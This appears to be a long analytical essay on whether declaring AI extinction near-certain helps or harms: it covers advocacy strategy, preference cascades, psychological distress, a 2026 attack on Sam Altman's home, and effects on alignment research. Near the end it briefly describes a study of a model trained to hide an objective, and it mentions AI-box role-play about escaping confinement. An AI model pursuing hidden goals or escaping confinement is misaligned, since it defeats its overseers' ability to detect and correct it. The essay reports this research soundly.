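In an essay for MIRI, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to say what they really feared. Their boldest answer was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were worried that AI would improve itself until a superintelligence wiped everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

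Soares's main evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought that he and Yudkowsky had approached only seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. People the two reached through remote personal connections also responded well, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry. Soares acknowledged that few of the celebrities he emailed cold wrote back, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately.

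This is evidence that serious people will publicly endorse a blunt message, but nobody sent the same people a more cautious book for comparison. The groups that mostly declined, AI workers and elected officials, are the ones whose public support would matter most. The official at the dinner already agreed with Soares, so the guests had no need to be so careful, but this doesn't show that blunt talk persuades officials who don't already agree.

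Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that roughly required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to talk explicitly about extinction and propose stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill instead, and the governor vetoed it. The friend, who had helped write the bill, concluded that even the weakened version had been slightly too controversial. Soares noted that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance spoke of AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary new industry. He thought the bill had encouraged this, because asking only for annual reports suggested that its supporters did not really expect everyone to die.

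Soares admitted that each of them could explain the veto by what they already believed. The friend was later surprised by the book's endorsements, but wasn't sure the bill should have been bolder, since a message that works in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued that a stronger bill would have been even less likely to pass. He thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and he gave much of the credit to people who had spent years presenting blunt arguments and demonstrations to politicians. Both causes probably contributed, and neither man had evidence that could separate their effects.

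An organiser at the campaign group PauseAI once hoped that people who joined over other complaints about AI would come to see the danger of extinction. PauseAI got its material into a Facebook group of some 80,000 people opposed to generative AI in art, but nobody took it up. Its campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants the group to put extinction first in everything it does. This is only one group's experience, and it can't show that a message about extinction would have done better with the same audience, but it is evidence against the assumption that milder complaints always recruit more people.

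Other anecdotes favour caution. The commenter who had talked to people in AI policy told a second-hand story about someone in Washington who admitted to fearing an AI takeover and lost standing as a result. The commenter also thought that clumsy advocates make it harder for other advocates to be heard. Staffers who have dismissed an idea as foolish may dismiss it again when a better-prepared group presents it six months later.

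### How one speaker might start a cascade

Leahy and Alfour said other people's silence was one of the biggest direct obstacles to their work. Many listeners told the two that they were in a minority even among people worried about AI. Companies could point to that community's support for scaling policies, and Dario Amodei had called a moratorium the most extreme version of an extreme position. Leahy and Alfour wanted respected organisations to state their fears first, then safety staff at the AI companies, then the companies' leaders. Alfour later wrote that each insider who speaks frankly makes it easier for others to agree on the risks.

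The economist Timur Kuran studied this kind of silence. He defines preference falsification, as quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*, as publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference. In *Now out of Never* (1991), he used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised even the people who took part. East Europeans had hidden their dislike of their governments so well that they misled one another, and the governments looked invincible. Opposition could therefore grow explosively once enough people lost their fear. A preference cascade is a rapid shift of this kind, in which people voice a private belief because others have begun to.

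Granovetter (1978) modeled this mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. At that point the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks, so the threshold falls as the person becomes less afraid of the risk of acting alone. At each step, everyone whose threshold is no higher than the number already acting joins in, and the process ends when nobody new joins.

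Suppose ten insiders all privately think AI development should stop, but each will say so publicly only after a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. Raising the threshold of 1 to 2 increases the average only from 4.5 to 4.6, but then nobody is willing to speak second, so nine of the ten stay silent.

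The table shows how much difference one more blunt speaker could make, assuming that the speaker is an outsider who speaks regardless of what anyone else does, and that the insiders give the outsider's voice as much weight as one of their own.

| Thresholds of the ten insiders | Insiders who speak | Insiders who speak once the outsider does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 10 |
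| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten people at 1 | 0 | 10 |
| One at 0, nine at 5 | 1 | 1 |

The outsider brings out nine people in the second group, ten in the third and nobody in the others. The third group is the best case for the pessimists because all ten members are very willing to speak, but each is waiting for somebody else to begin. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for everyone in a group of *N* to join. For every *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, the number of people with a threshold of *L* or less must be greater than *L*. The cascade stops at the lowest *L* where this fails.

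Macy and Evtushenko also ran simulations in which people sometimes act before their threshold is met, or hold back after it is. A little of this randomness let cascades cross small gaps and could start one without a committed instigator. That makes a cascade more likely in groups like the second and third, but makes any particular blunt speaker less essential. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) used simulations to test whether Kuran's theory can explain why political cascades are possible but rare.

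Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how much agreement people are hiding. Silence alone doesn't show agreement, since people who disagree are silent too, and Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what a group does. MIRI and Soares report a lot of private agreement, but they have a stake in the matter, and others can't check those conversations.

Most of the people who answered Bensinger's 2021 survey did not consider doom near-certain. They could honestly join a cascade of people saying that the danger is serious, perhaps even that development should stop, but not one saying that everyone will die. The one-sentence statement of 2023 suited such people better, because it called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority without giving a probability. As a joint statement, it also let people speak without having to go first. The heads of DeepMind,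 Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures.

The model also assumes that each new speaker makes it easier for the rest to speak, but an embarrassing one might make it harder. If the first person's manner leads the second to wait for one more ally, the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the cascade ends there. Yudkowsky recognised this danger in 2022, when he advised readers against wailing about doom in the streets because people would come to associate the belief with those who can't control their emotions. The policy commenter thought it would sound much less strange if 50 people from well-known institutions put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, "instead of just that weird, longstanding kooky-guy, Eliezer Yudkowsky".

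### What honesty leaves undecided

Soares uses "courage" to describe the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. He would approve of someone telling a listener that AI is their most likely cause of death, if the speaker believes it. He objects when people who consider the danger substantial say it deserves attention "even if" the chance is very small. One commenter who rejects the book's thesis still agreed with him about shame, and thought people could be just as confident in stating a milder position, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it.

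Shlegeris agreed that speakers shouldn't sound ashamed, but warned them not to treat a disputed claim as obvious. Listeners may conclude that the speaker thinks they are stupid, or feel unable to ask why they should believe the claim. Soares replied that nobody should condescend or pretend. He worried about people who get so used to arguing over whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent that they sound unsure in front of officials, even though everyone in the argument agrees that the race to superintelligence is reckless.

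Someone who put the chance of doom at 25 percent answered that the difference does matter. At that estimate, they argued, a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse, so they couldn't honestly say "this should stop" without saying how. They compared the slogan to Iranian leftists' call for the end of the Shah's regime, which turned out to be a poor slogan because so much depended on how the regime ended.

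MIRI also chooses what to emphasise. In a discussion of its 2024 strategy, a supporter explained that Yudkowsky called alignment an unsolved problem in his TIME article and TED talk without going into exactly how hard he thinks it is. MIRI planned to keep its popular book short and put the complications online, and hoped that readers would then follow it on social media and see regular reminders of the message. These choices aren't dishonest, but honesty doesn't require them. A pessimist who answers "99 percent" when an official asks has met the duty to be honest. Printing the figure on a poster or repeating it to strangers every day needs a separate justification, based on its effect on the audience.

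Critics also doubt that outsiders value candour as highly as the pessimists do. People regularly tell Soares that he is an idealist in love with truth who won't face a trade-off between honesty and effectiveness. Someone told Alfour that it is normal to be dishonest in public. Chicago Booth describes work by Huppert and Levine on when and why people value dishonesty in leaders. It also cites a 2025 Pew survey in 25 countries, in which nearly half of respondents said that few or none of their elected officials were honest. People who expect so little honesty may not reward it.

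Alfour answers that he wants to change what people consider normal, and that lying in public deserves blame however common it is. MIRI thinks that weary audiences will notice someone who doesn't talk like a politician. Soares argues that people become suspicious when a speaker's proposals don't match the danger described. His argument assumes the least about the audience, since listeners can notice a mismatch without caring about honesty for its own sake. But a moderate who thinks the risk is 25 percent, says so, and proposes measures to match would avoid that suspicion as easily as a pessimist.

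## Despair, burnout and desperate acts among people who accept the message

An honest statement can still harm the people who believe it. The belief that AI doom is nearly certain is unusually hard to bear, because it implies that everyone the believer loves is doomed and that one person can do little to change this. Someone who accepts it might sleep badly, lose interest in work, stop planning for old age, or decide that the usual rules no longer apply.

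Each of these harms needs its own kind of evidence. Grief can be a healthy response to terrible news, and a person's own account is good evidence of it. Clinicians have questionnaires for measuring chronic anxiety. The best evidence of lost motivation would come from following people for months to see who works less or quits. Violence is too rare for surveys to detect. If one listener in five million turned violent, a message that reached ten million people would lead to two attacks on average, but a survey of 10,000 listeners would have only about a 1 in 500 chance of including an attacker.

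### Testimony of distress and relief

Yudkowsky's April 2022 post brought one reader to tears. The reader asked for mental health guidance and guessed that thinking about doom every day hurt roughly 10 to 40 percent of AI researchers "pretty badly", but admitted knowing little about how those researchers felt. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish described talking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish took this as proof that the effect was real, but didn't know how large it was.

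Other readers found the post steadying. One compared it to falling out of an illusion and noticing the ground underfoot, and said life was more joyful and creative there. Another had assumed that experts would deal with the problem, but decided to start working on it after the post and a technical report on alignment convinced them that nobody knew what to do. A third decided to reorganise their life "somewhat radically".

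All of these people wrote soon after reading, so nobody can tell how long the distress lasted or whether the new recruit did any research. Anyone who found the subject unbearable and stopped reading about it is also missing from the thread.

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025) revisits a short list of advice its writer had published in April 2022, which told readers to be gentle with themselves and not to act rashly or alone. Three years later, the writer thought the advice was sound but inadequate for coping with the expectation that everything they valued would be destroyed within a decade or two. They put the chance of things going well at perhaps 3 or 5 percent, and compared the feeling to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone has it. They had recently become a parent and didn't know whether their daughter would live to be a teenager.

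The guide is clearly an account of grief, but its writer isn't typical of the public. They had expected technology to let them and their family live for thousands of years, so they had more to lose than someone who expects to die at eighty. They also went on living fairly normally, enjoying food, music and time with their child, though thoughts of doom sometimes spoiled the moment.

Climate activists have faced a similar problem for longer. A member of the group Scientist Rebellion told readers of the 2022 post that some activists had become so depressed, even suicidal, that they could no longer act, and that this was becoming a main threat to the movement. The group set up training and task forces in response. The member said that burnout fell and that people did not need optimism to keep going. This is an insider's report about a different danger, but it suggests that a movement can reduce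 the psychological damage without changing its forecast.

A survey of wellbeing among AI safety researchers can measure how common distress is, which testimony can't. But it will miss those who despaired and left the field, and it will include distress from long hours and insecure funding as well as from belief in doom. Separating these causes would require asking people what they believe and when they came to believe it, then continuing to survey those who leave.

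Burnout may not be worst among the most pessimistic. Yudkowsky burned out when he thought humanity's chances were about even, before he lost most of his hope. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* suggests working harder when there is a clear and specific hope, and sacrificing less of the present when there isn't. Someone who thinks survival depends on them may be under more strain than someone who thinks it is almost out of reach, though the second person is more likely to lose heart.

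### Study, savings and family

Near-certainty could change people's plans far more than serious worry does. A 30-year-old saving for retirement at 65 might expect the money to be worthless if AI kills everyone first. If they put the chance of that at 25 percent, their savings would have to grow about 0.8 percent a year faster to make up for the risk, a difference most people would barely notice. At 99 percent, the savings would have to grow about 14 percent a year faster, which almost no investment does reliably. The same reasoning applies to a long degree or any other sacrifice whose benefits come decades later.

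These figures depend on an assumed deadline, but public statements of doom often don't give one. Someone who hears "99 percent" without a date can't tell whether to stop saving for retirement.

Whether a changed plan counts as harm also depends on whether the forecast is right. Spending retirement savings at 40 is sensible if the world ends ten years later and disastrous if it doesn't. A panic attack is bad either way, but critics who count abandoned plans as a harm are assuming that the message is wrong, or at least too confident. That assumption may be right, but pessimists won't share it.

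*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* recommends a modest adjustment to the balance between enjoying good things now ("harvesting") and preparing for later ones ("sowing"). In theory a high chance of doom favours harvesting, but the writer thinks the right balance depends mostly on what a person needs to stay healthy. They wouldn't retire to the countryside, because they can't rule out a miracle and believe a good person would keep trying. They had a child about two years after their outlook darkened, which shows that a near-certain estimate doesn't always lead people to give up on the future.

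### How much harm comes from the message

A person may be distressed by a belief they would have reached anyway. Suppose 100 readers of a message that AI doom is near-certain would have come to believe it anyway, and the message persuades 50 more. If 30 percent of believers are badly distressed, compared with 5 percent of everyone else, a survey would find 45 distressed believers, but the message would have added only 12 or 13 cases.

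The message could also change how believers cope. If it lowered the share of distressed believers from 30 to 20 percent, slightly fewer of the thousand would be distressed than if nobody had read it. Yudkowsky hoped "dignity" would have an effect like this. But if the message made existing believers feel worse, the number distressed would rise even if it persuaded nobody new.

The 2022 thread suggests that the message made some readers believe doom was likely, while others kept their own estimates. One commenter wrote that they considered doom the most likely outcome because Yudkowsky and MIRI did, and they trusted the quality of MIRI's reasoning. Another kept their estimate of a roughly 30 percent chance of success, but was glad to know what Yudkowsky thought. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* attributes the gloom of that spring to "a few events", so the post was not the only possible cause,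 and people who follow AI closely can become frightened without MIRI's influence.

Distress can also lead people to believe in doom. The guide's writer suspects that predicting doom can make people depressed, but also that depression makes every prediction bleaker. The writer also feels drawn to certainty, because uncertainty is hard to live with and bad news hurts less once hope has gone. If that is common, some people announce near-certain doom partly because it is easier to bear than a 60 percent chance. A study that finds more depression among people with high estimates of doom would not show whether the depression or the estimate came first.

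### Living with a high estimate

Several people who take the danger seriously say that a grim outlook doesn't have to lead to despair. Ladish stopped letting his estimate set his mood because that wasn't helping him, and he thinks people can stay hopeful despite long odds. Another writer said they could contemplate doom calmly after they stopped wanting it to go away and grasping for hope. They credited meditation and planned to keep working against the danger, but admitted that the calm might be a fluke and that they had barely explained how to achieve it. A parent who replied preferred "righteous fury", which they found more motivating than lonely hopelessness, though they accepted that outrage distorts judgement and can provoke violence.

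*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* takes nearly the opposite approach to Ladish's. Its writer refuses to feel better by looking away, and tries to leave room for painful feelings without fighting them. The method draws on acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments. The person accepts the feeling, which is nearly always bearable, but should still try to change the situation. With practice they can notice an impulse to escape the feeling and ask whether acting on it would do any good. The guide suggests that people who can't think about anything except doom may have a separate mental health problem. It recommends exposure and response prevention, a therapy in which people face what frightens them without performing their usual rituals for relief.

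This is one person's adaptation of treatments for other problems, so it can't show how well they work for fear of AI. The advice to eat, sleep, see friends and keep having fun is safe for almost anyone.

The guide also argues that false comfort does harm. Its writer thinks humanity is in danger because too many people believe what is pleasant and convenient, and sees no sense in doing the same.

That is a good objection to pretending, but some comforting claims are true. A person who overestimates the risk suffers more than the facts justify, and showing them the mistake would make them happier and better informed. The pessimists can't rule this out just by appealing to the value of truth, because the moderates dispute that 97 percent is the true figure. The guide itself tells depressed readers to take extra care over their predictions.

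### Rash plans and the few who might act on them

Readers of the April 2022 post soon discussed desperate measures. One suggested returning to schemes that people had rejected as too risky, arguing that a cornered rat should always fight. Another could imagine a third world war being a great thing if each side wrecked the other's data centres and chip factories. Yudkowsky asked the first commenter whether the plan was to do something bad when, even if it worked, everyone would almost certainly die anyway. He also thought such schemes would damage the reputations of people doing more patient work.

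Ladish wrote that most violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. He considered his critic's fear of a few reckless readers legitimate, but thought people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. The example is not very reassuring, because the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

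### The attack on Sam Altman's home

A 2026 criminal case lends some support to the critic's fear. Early on April 10, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a small fire at a gate and injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

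Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive and carried a document calling for the killing of other AI executives and investors. The city's district attorney added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026).

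*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reported that the document also discussed AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". It allegedly said that anyone who urges others to kill must lead by example to prove their sincerity. PauseAI said the man had no role in the group, but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".

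These are allegations, and the man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing in July, the court heard that he had a mental health diagnosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment.

If the quoted passages are his, fear of extinction was part of how he justified the attack. That links the attack to what the pessimists warn about, but only loosely to their claim that it is nearly certain. The passages don't show who persuaded him, or whether he would have done the same after hearing a lower estimate. A 25 percent chance of extinction means two billion expected deaths, which would be more than enough to justify an attack to someone inclined to reason that way. If the court accepts his lawyer's account of his illness,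 it is even harder to know what he would have done without the warnings.

He could also have heard about the risk of extinction from people in the AI industry. After the attack, Altman said fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* noted that Altman himself had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

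Some critics blame Yudkowsky, including the engineer John Alioto, who argued in a debate hosted by Liron Shapira that Yudkowsky's violent rhetoric had helped create the moment. They mainly disputed Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article, in which he said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Shapira replied that people can warn of an urgent danger without calling for lawless violence. Yudkowsky had proposed that states enforce a treaty, which is very different from asking individuals to attack companies. An unstable reader might still miss the difference, but the cause would then be the policy and its wording, and a moderate who supported the same treaty would face the same complaint.

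Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents. People oppose AI for many reasons, including lost jobs and higher electricity bills, so we can't attribute the rise to warnings of extinction without knowing what the people making the threats believed.

### Why violence would fail, and what speakers owe their listeners

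Yudkowsky responded to the attack with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which argues that unlawful violence can't prevent superintelligence, however certain someone is of the danger. He argued that a ban has to hold everywhere, because a superintelligence built in one country would kill people in all the others. He also argued that no single executive is indispensable, since Google would replace the head of Google DeepMind if he tried to close it.

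Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would only postpone everyone's death a little, whereas preventing one coal plant leaves the world slightly cooler. He compared violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which wouldn't work no matter how sure the parent was of the diagnosis. He wants only states to use force, under laws that people can predict and obey.

One commenter agreed with him but thought the puppy comparison would mean nothing to the people who most needed persuading. An attacker probably sees Altman as a cause of the race to build AI and expects that removing him would buy time. The commenter suggested a closer comparison, a parent who kills smokers to stop a child's cancer from returning.

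The argument also depends partly on Yudkowsky's pessimism. He thinks a short delay is worth almost nothing, while many moderates think more time for research could make a real difference. Those moderates need other reasons to reject violence. The obvious one is that attacking people is wrong. Yudkowsky also argues that violence loses a movement the sympathy of politicians and the public, and he says statistics show that nonviolent movements succeed more often.

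A commenter who had reviewed the research on protests was 80 percent confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40 percent confident that they backfire. Someone objected that successful violent groups play down their violence afterwards, and that few scholars would want to publish a paper favouring violence. Another commenter neither expected nor hoped that sane people would refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Yudkowsky hasn't persuaded everyone who follows these arguments closely.

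Yudkowsky accepts that leaders should ask their supporters to stay peaceful, and says they do. The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the vast majority of prominent people who fear extinction from AI have opposed such violence for years. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can demand that leaders succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He also doesn't think society should stop discussing a danger, especially one that threatens everyone, because a disturbed person might react badly.

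That is a strong reason to speak, but it doesn't settle how. Mowshowitz expects it to become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats. The riskiest message is probably one that combines near-certain death, named culprits and no lawful remedy. Pessimists can avoid the last two without hiding their estimate. They can criticise what companies do while making plain that removing any individual wouldn't help, and they can give frightened listeners something legal to do, such as writing to a legislator in support of a treaty.

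## Effects on who joins alignment research and what they work on

Critics think declarations of near-certain doom reduce the amount of useful alignment research in three ways. Outsiders may dismiss the field because its best-known figure sounds extreme. Researchers may lose heart when someone they respect tells them that every plan will fail. Others may stay motivated but abandon work that would help only if the pessimists are wrong.

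### Outsiders who find the message extreme

One reader of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post said their brother had decided not to worry about AGI because of Yudkowsky. The brother saw him as a respected "alarmist" who came across as a cult leader. The main examples were Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help create it, and Yudkowsky's secrecy about role-playing experiments in which he had played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. Neither had much to do with forecasts of doom. The brother concluded that the community's arguments weren't worth his time.

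The same post drew in one reader who had been leaving the problem to experts and now urged everyone else to work on it too. Another commenter thought that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have heard of the problem or believed in it. A third said that most people who actively dislike him are already set on a career he is telling them to leave, but admitted having a biased sample. If that is right, he puts off working AI researchers in particular, whose skills alignment needs.

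In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) presented eight introductory texts and talks about AI safety, some three and a half hours of material, to about 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning (ML) conferences. Each participant rated every item on seven-point scales for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

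Participants' favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, by the ML researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about the risks came second, followed by pieces by Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and, last, Joe Carlsmith. Participants tended to prefer technical material that ML researchers had written for their colleagues. In their comments, they often complained about philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and they asked for empirical evidence.

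A commenter pointed out that the two least popular pieces, by Cotra and Carlsmith, may also have been the two most direct about existential risk. Carlsmith is not a pessimist, though. His 2021 report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. ML researchers can evidently dislike a calm argument that gives a low probability, so some of the hostility that the pessimists' critics blame on near-certainty probably comes from the subject or the philosophical style.

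The study was a small pilot, and it included nothing by Yudkowsky. Participants knew who had written each piece. They also went through the pieces in a set order, so an early one could affect how they judged a later one. The gap between the top two was small enough to be due to chance. Gates and Burns measured whether people liked the material, not whether it changed their minds or their work. One commenter worried that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to topics that matter less for survival.

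Gates had earlier interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI and their interest in alignment. Five or six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This suggests that researchers will listen to someone who raises the danger and lets them argue back, though an effect on their beliefs doesn't mean they changed careers.

A newer study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), compared the effects of four readings. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academic researchers. Each participant read one randomly assigned text and rated their agreement with nine statements before and after. Three of the texts were warnings: Russell's summary of the alignment problem, an older essay on dangerous technologies by Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario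 by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant difference between the readings. Participants thought Russell's was the most convincing. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Since none of the texts declared doom near-certain, the study can't show whether a more extreme one would have driven people away.

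The survey does suggest that a researcher who thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates may still be willing to work on alignment. Before the reading, 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements.

Many participants also knew little about the arguments. In Field's sample, 63 percent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. If reading does change minds, a messenger who makes people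 refuse to read, as the brother did, does more harm than one who only provokes disagreement.

### Researchers who hear that every plan will fail

In a September 2021 session that MIRI published, someone asked Yudkowsky how he felt about the growth of the AI safety community, and he answered, "Very grim". He thought almost everyone was avoiding the hard problems and doing work that would predictably be useless against a superintelligence. He attributed this to incentives, since people like projects they know will succeed and lead to a publishable paper. He expected extra money to produce more low-quality work.

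He did make exceptions. He thought Christiano's ideas were wrong but valued him as one of the few people trying to have fundamental ideas at all. He said that with ten more like him, something might go right. He thought Olah was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late".

An anonymous participant objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he probably valued solving small problems over decades no less than the participant did, but he expected AGI sooner and thought alignment was harder. His low opinion of the research therefore rests partly on his forecast. Someone who expects AGI later could accept his criticism of a particular paper and still think the field is making useful progress.

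A leading researcher told Ladish about losing motivation, which shows that declaring doom near-certain can discourage people the field badly needs. This account is second-hand and concerns one person, and Ladish doesn't say whether the researcher did less work. In the discussion of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish also said Yudkowsky was great at finding flaws in people's plans and wanted him to continue, but thought this did little to motivate anyone to come up with better ones.

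Harsh criticism can save people years of wasted effort. Christiano (2022) accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that many alignment projects make no progress on the main difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards whatever is easiest to work on. One participant in the 2021 session wanted Yudkowsky's advice because he might foresee dead ends that others would miss, and Yudkowsky agreed that he saw a lot of them. Another person wrote that they would take their own plan to Yudkowsky first, because he plainly wasn't trying to seem polite or impressive.

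But criticism only helps researchers choose projects if it separates better ones from worse ones. Suppose nine projects out of ten are worthless. A critic who says all ten will fail is right about nine but doesn't identify the one worth keeping, and a researcher who believes the critic will drop that one too. Yudkowsky's remarks about Christiano and Olah were useful in this way. But when asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were in charge, he first answered that he didn't know.

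Declaring doom near-certain may also discourage people from sharing their ideas. After Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, one researcher wrote a private list of disagreements with it, and mentioned the list only when Christiano published his own. Yudkowsky asked why it had been private, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until somebody prominent did. One commenter replied that when a community leader writes a long, angry post about everyone else's useless efforts, people stop proposing plans because they don't want to add noise or look stupid. Another said they would never post their questions on LessWrong. A third thought that most people stay quiet for ordinary reasons, such as still learning the subject. One reader, however, became more hopeful about alignment after reading *AGI Ruin* because it contained no new kind of obstacle.

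Many of these complaints were about contempt more than pessimism. One commenter said the problem with Yudkowsky's recent posts was how insulting they were, not how gloomy. Either can occur without the other, since someone can put humanity's chances at 1 percent without calling other people's research fake. But the gloom did discourage some people. One commenter had spoken to several who were "pretty down" after reading the posts, and felt much better on learning that Christiano put the risk of losing control to AI at around 20 percent.

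### Work that would help if the pessimists are wrong

Researchers who accept that ordinary research can't solve alignment in time may stay motivated but leave it for a long shot or for political campaigning. That is reasonable if the pessimists are right, but if they are wrong, the field loses work that might have mattered. MIRI is the clearest example of a group that acted on such a view, since it now gives alignment research a lower priority. But it made that change after its own research programme had largely failed, so the decision may have been sound.

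Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people will have to align the first dangerously powerful AI without a second chance, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments before then. He points out that researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study and standards they can't yet meet for understanding AI systems, and that they can make progress on both by trial and error. He fears that companies will press ahead without solving alignment because nothing forces them to solve it first, but he considers that a problem with institutions more than with the science.

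He also thinks that when one version of a technique fails, Yudkowsky is too quick to conclude that research on the technique won't help. Future researchers can choose the details, so a critic has to show that it's unlikely any version will work. Suppose a technique has 20 possible versions, each with a 3 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one works. If the only thing that could defeat them is a single hidden obstacle that would defeat them all, the chance is still only 3 percent.

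Yudkowsky thinks alignment has deep difficulties that would defeat most approaches at once. Christiano thinks nobody knows yet whether it does, because society has put so little effort into the problem. He doesn't treat MIRI's lack of success as strong evidence that alignment is this hard, since he thinks MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

Christiano warns researchers against assuming that alignment will be easy in some convenient way, and says that even if it does turn out to be easy, people will probably guess wrong about why. But one commenter on his post thought it was fine to focus on situations where alignment is fairly easy and make sure humanity survives those. The arithmetic of log odds supports this focus when a pessimist might be wrong.

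*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* relays a different argument for continuing, which it credits to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Even if humanity is probably doomed, working hard to save it could be worth as much, on average, as saving a planet's whole civilisation. The argument assumes that survival would lead to far more future lives than there are people alive today. If it led to a thousand times as many, raising the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points would be worth as much, on average, as saving everyone now living.

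Greenblatt's argument is a good answer to someone who wants to quit just because the odds are poor. It has less force for people who care mainly about those already alive, or who share Speyer's distrust of such calculations. It also doesn't settle whether ordinary alignment research is worth doing. Yudkowsky believes most of it adds nothing to the chance of survival, and if he is right, the prospect of a vast future doesn't make that work worthwhile. Anyone deciding whether to stay in such research still needs to judge whether Christiano is right about how research makes progress.

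Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, partly tests that disagreement. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that when AI became dangerous, researchers would be able to point to an interesting pattern in one of its layers but not to say whether the AI was plotting to kill them. Christiano called him unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and mostly ignorant of the current state of the field, though Christiano also thought many of its enthusiasts were too optimistic.

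Results since then have been mixed. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included interpretability tools. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, one of the field's most popular tools, after a simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests. The Anthropic exercise addressed something close to Yudkowsky's question and is evidence that this research can be useful. It doesn't show that the research will be enough, because the model was far from superintelligent and the successful teams could search its training data.

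People went into interpretability despite Yudkowsky's low expectations. By 2025 about 120 people worked in ten groups that specialised in it, and nine of those groups had started in 2022 or later.

### Growth from 2022 to 2026

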